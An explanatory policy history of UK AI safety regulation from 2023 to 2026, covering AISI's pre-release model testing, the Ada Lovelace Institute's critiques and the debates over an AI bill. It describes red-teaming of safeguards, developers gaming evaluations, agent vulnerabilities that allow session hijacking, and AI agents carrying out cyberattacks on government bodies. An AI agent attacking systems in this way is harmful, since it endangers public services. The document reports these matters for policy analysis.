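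On 8 November, Birtwistle responded to the speech by telling Research Live that there could be "no substitute for legislation". He argued that existing data protection and equality laws did not protect people well enough and that regulators had no legal obligation to consider the white paper's principles. With no AI bill on the way, he saw the data bill as the only legislation left through which Parliament could influence how the UK regulated AI.

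The bill was an awkward choice for this purpose because the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to use it to strengthen protections that the government had designed it to loosen. In *Science and Technology in the King's Speech 2023* (2023), UK ministers confirmed that the bill would continue into the new session and promised that it would reduce nuisance calls and website consent pop-ups, make it easier to prove identity online, and give organisations more flexibility in handling personal data. The Institute had objected in July to several of the bill's changes, which would have relaxed the rules on automated decisions, limited most of the existing accountability requirements to high-risk uses of data, and reduced the Information Commissioner's freedom to issue guidance independently of ministers. Even if MPs had removed everything the Institute disliked, they would mainly have helped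 people facing automated decisions about jobs or benefits, without giving AISI any new powers.

The bill did not pass before the general election of July 2024. An AI bill begun in November 2023 would also have run out of time if it had taken the year Donelan expected. The new Labour government planned a Digital Information and Smart Data Bill that would keep many of the old bill's changes to how the Information Commissioner's Office is run, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*.

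## Model testing and UK legislation, 2024 to 2026

Problems with the voluntary testing agreement emerged within six months. On 17 May 2024, the week before the Seoul summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first* (2024) argued that AISI was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It cited press reports that three of the four major foundation model developers had not given AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models.

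Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with AISI before releasing them, and that only Google DeepMind had, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving AISI time to test it.

In their replies, the companies did not dispute that they had agreed to something. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson said an American company should only have to follow American rules, although the US and UK governments had agreed to work together on testing. Others at the labs worried that testing might leak trade secrets or slow down releases.

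It is less clear that anyone broke a promise. The testing statement did not commit any company to hand over a model, and the government did not publish the terms of any access agreement. The Institute wrote that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to pre-release access. Meta is not on that list, and the newsletter does not mention Microsoft, so these were not the same four companies that Politico had asked about. Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear both among the companies that promised access and among those that failed to provide it.

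Readers of the newsletter also argued about this, and one concluded that the companies had probably made a verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but had not broken any specific written commitment. That is the most plausible reading of the evidence, but it is hardly a defence of the arrangement, because outsiders could not check what the companies owed AISI.

### The case against relying on evaluations

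The Institute doubted that AISI's tests would be enough even with full access. AISI mostly evaluated models rather than the products built on them. Evaluators commonly use benchmarking, which scores a model on a standard set of questions, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Developers can game both by training a model on the questions that evaluators will ask or by choosing the tests that suit it. AISI might also examine one version of a model while the public gets another, because a company can change the safety features after the test and a customer who fine-tunes the model may remove them. The Ada Lovelace Institute called this a "bait-and-switch" problem.

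Its third objection, which it had also made before the summit, was that safety depends on how a model is used. Engineers testing a car engine know roughly what drivers will do with it, but nobody knows what people will do with a general-purpose model, so testing GPT-4 reveals little about the safety of an app built on it.

This is a strong objection to using model tests to judge hiring software or a medical chatbot, but it is weaker for the dangers that AISI mainly studies. To assess whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know what a determined user could get out of it, and a laboratory is a reasonable place to find out. Testing again after release also partly solves the problem of changing versions.

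The Institute based the article partly on *Under the radar* (2024), which it published that summer. *Under the radar* drew on a literature review and on interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society between January and April 2024. It found no agreed terminology or standard set of methods. Evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access, and affected communities had little say in what was tested. Interviewees also reported that a bad result might not change a company's decision to release a model. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are.

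The researchers recommended keeping some test questions secret, funding basic research on evaluation, and certifying independent assessors. They also ranked three ways governments could use evaluations, from most to least workable: exploring risks, investigating a particular model or company, and deciding whether a model may go on sale.

That ranking fits poorly with the Institute's May 2024 article, which demanded the third use. The article compared AISI to a drug regulator that had to test medicines by the manufacturer's own standards and could not refuse approval. Real drug companies can help decide what a clinical trial should measure, but the regulator decides whether the medicine goes on sale. The Institute concluded that testing AI without similar powers was not "meaningful".

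Drug regulators have trials that predict fairly well what a medicine will do to patients, but the Institute's own research showed that AI has no equivalent. The Institute argued that approval powers would push companies and researchers to develop better tests. Perhaps they would, but a regulator with the power to delay a release after a worrying result could use it without waiting for better tests.

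The Institute wanted Parliament to let AISI and other regulators demand access to models, their training data and their documentation, including estimates of energy and water use and information about working conditions. It also wanted them to have the power to block dangerous releases and remove unsafe products from the market. It wanted AISI to work with sector regulators to test products in use, and suggested starting with Red Box, an AI tool the government was piloting. It warned that safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year and that industry might have to pay through fees or levies.

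### AISI's testing record

AISI published its first results in the same month. According to its *Fourth progress report*, it had tested models in April for their cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to act autonomously and the strength of their safeguards. All the models were already publicly available, so the tests did not show that AISI could get access to models before their release.

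The government renamed AISI on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, whose agenda had disappointed the Ada Lovelace Institute. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start" and announced a new team on criminal misuse, according to Sims in *Security Matters* magazine. When a minister described AISI's work that October, she listed cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, crime and autonomous systems. She did not mention bias or discrimination, which had been in AISI's original remit. The Ada Lovelace Institute had instead wanted AISI to move towards everyday uses and less advanced systems.

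AISI got much better access to models in 2025, though, than the Institute had expected. In May 2024 the Institute had complained that evaluators could usually only send prompts to a model. The law firm Burges Salmon has summarised AISI's later tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks online. For these tests, OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse dangerous requests, and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations for safety. Such access lets testers see both what a model could do without safeguards and how the safeguards fail.

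AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing the products, how it enforces its usage policies and how it trains the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a user's session remotely or impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed both within one working day.

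These tests are the best evidence for the voluntary approach. OpenAI gave a public body sensitive access and made its products safer as a result, though the law required neither. However, OpenAI could fix these faults and still release the products, so the tests do not show what a company would do if AISI found a danger it could avoid only by withholding a model.

Other companies were less consistent. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 lawmakers had accused the company in August 2025 of breaking commitments it made at the Seoul summit. Those commitments mainly concerned publishing information about a model's capabilities and risks, which Google DeepMind had not done when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. It also gave AISI the model only after release. In September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary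 model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with the testing bodies. Little more than a year earlier, Google DeepMind had reportedly cooperated, while OpenAI and Anthropic had not. AISI's access depended on what each company chose to do at the time, which is roughly what the Institute had warned about.

Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in August that only Britain and the United States had pre-release access to frontier models, and called this "really, really unique" in ITPro's *Reports*. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI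 risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models.

Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that the largest companies had weakened other important voluntary safety commitments. The highest grade it gave was a C+, to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, close to the original Taskforce's annual rate of funding and well below the £100 million the Ada Lovelace Institute gave as a typical minimum for a safety regulator. Because the AI Security Institute still withholds sensitive results, outsiders must judge its record largely from the successes it and the companies choose to describe.

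### The promised AI bill

By spring 2024, before they lost power, the Conservatives were planning "targeted, binding requirements" for frontier AI, and Taylor Wessing reported rumours of a draft law that would make the companies' testing commitments compulsory. Labour then promised in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

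After Labour won the July 2024 election, the King's Speech repeated the promise in softer language. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*), but it did not list an AI bill among those it planned to introduce.

In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute published five tests for the AI bill it still expected. The first concerned who would decide what counted as safe. MLex reported that the Institute wanted the law to bring AI into line with aviation and pharmaceuticals on safety and enforcement. The Institute thought a draft could appear by April or May 2026 if ministers began a consultation in late October, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*.

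This was too optimistic. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Late that year Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill". In an opinion article, *Great public expectations*, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute responded that the public would not trust AI unless companies had to make it "safe before sale". Narayan repeated the point-of-use argument in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The King's Speech on 13 May again contained no AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026).

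The Institute had objected in July 2023 that regulation at the point of use begins only after a model is released. Labour's 2024 manifesto promise was aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, so ministers did not address it by pointing to regulation at the point of use.

### Pressure for a law in 2026

Support for legislation grew in Parliament. On 4 June a peer called for an AI bill "now" and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of government policy as "chronically insufficient", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In the same debate, a former minister praised the work of AISI, which the minister's government had created, but opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to weigh safety against growth and innovation.

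On 13 July, the Institute made its position more specific by proposing a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when they caused harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Institute credited AISI with "world-class" technical ability, a considerable change from its criticism in 2024. Its main complaint was now that AISI still depended on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to a regulator that could act on its findings. That May, the Institute had similarly warned that oversight of AI in the public sector relied too much on organisations assessing themselves, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

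Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July and gave Narayan a place in Cabinet meetings. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee found that developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, as the Institute had argued in July 2023. Michael Birtwistle had given evidence to the committee on a panel about who should be responsible for protecting human rights, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

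Birtwistle made the same argument about the summer's cyberattacks, in which AI agents targeted government bodies in several countries. He told Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, that only the companies behind the agents could have changed the outcome, so only they could be responsible.

In August Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing before release if it became the right way to protect the public, but at Labour's conference the next month he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the computing power to build superintelligence and that copyright law already prevented companies from training frontier models there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks being sued, but that is different from a ban, and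 no British law was "framed specifically at frontier models". Narayan also did not account for the main risk to Britain, which comes from models built abroad and used in the UK.

On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Smith (2026) opposed the change in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the more modest aim of understanding how cyber incidents involving AI happen and preventing them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later through secondary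 legislation, the rules they make under an existing Act.

Both descriptions may be accurate, since governments often take wide powers for a narrow purpose. Either way, the bill would cover a developer as a critical supplier to an organisation such as an energy company. That is a much less direct route to testing than the one the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed.

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found ten gaps in the UK's framework in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Among them were that the UK had no legal powers to access models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. The committee praised AISI's "invaluable work" but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to models, or action when AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety.

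### The risk of losing access

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models independently before release. He told the BBC that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it passed a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that creating a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American systems. AISI had recently found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours, so without that access the government would know less about a serious threat.

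There is some evidence that companies hold models back from stricter markets. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain the UK figure. The four-percentage-point difference between the UK and the EU is a better guide to how many releases stricter regulation might delay or prevent, although the EU's AI Act is only one of several laws that could account for it.

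The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them, including by demanding access to a model and fining its developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but not to submit models to the government for testing. Neither law tests the Ada Lovelace Institute's most ambitious proposal, which is to require approval before release, but both show that a government can impose binding duties and still have most new models released in its market.

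Britain has less bargaining power than the EU, and California is home to many of the companies it regulates. In 2024 the Institute argued that a market of nearly 70 million people was large enough for Britain to set conditions on its own, though it preferred joint action with the EU and the United States. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, also argued in December 2026 that Parliament could set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Neither had shown that companies would accept those terms, nor had Reynolds shown that they would leave. A limited right of access for AISI would require little more than the leading American companies already provided voluntarily.

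The government preferred to seek an international agreement on safeguards first, through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Byrne's committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.
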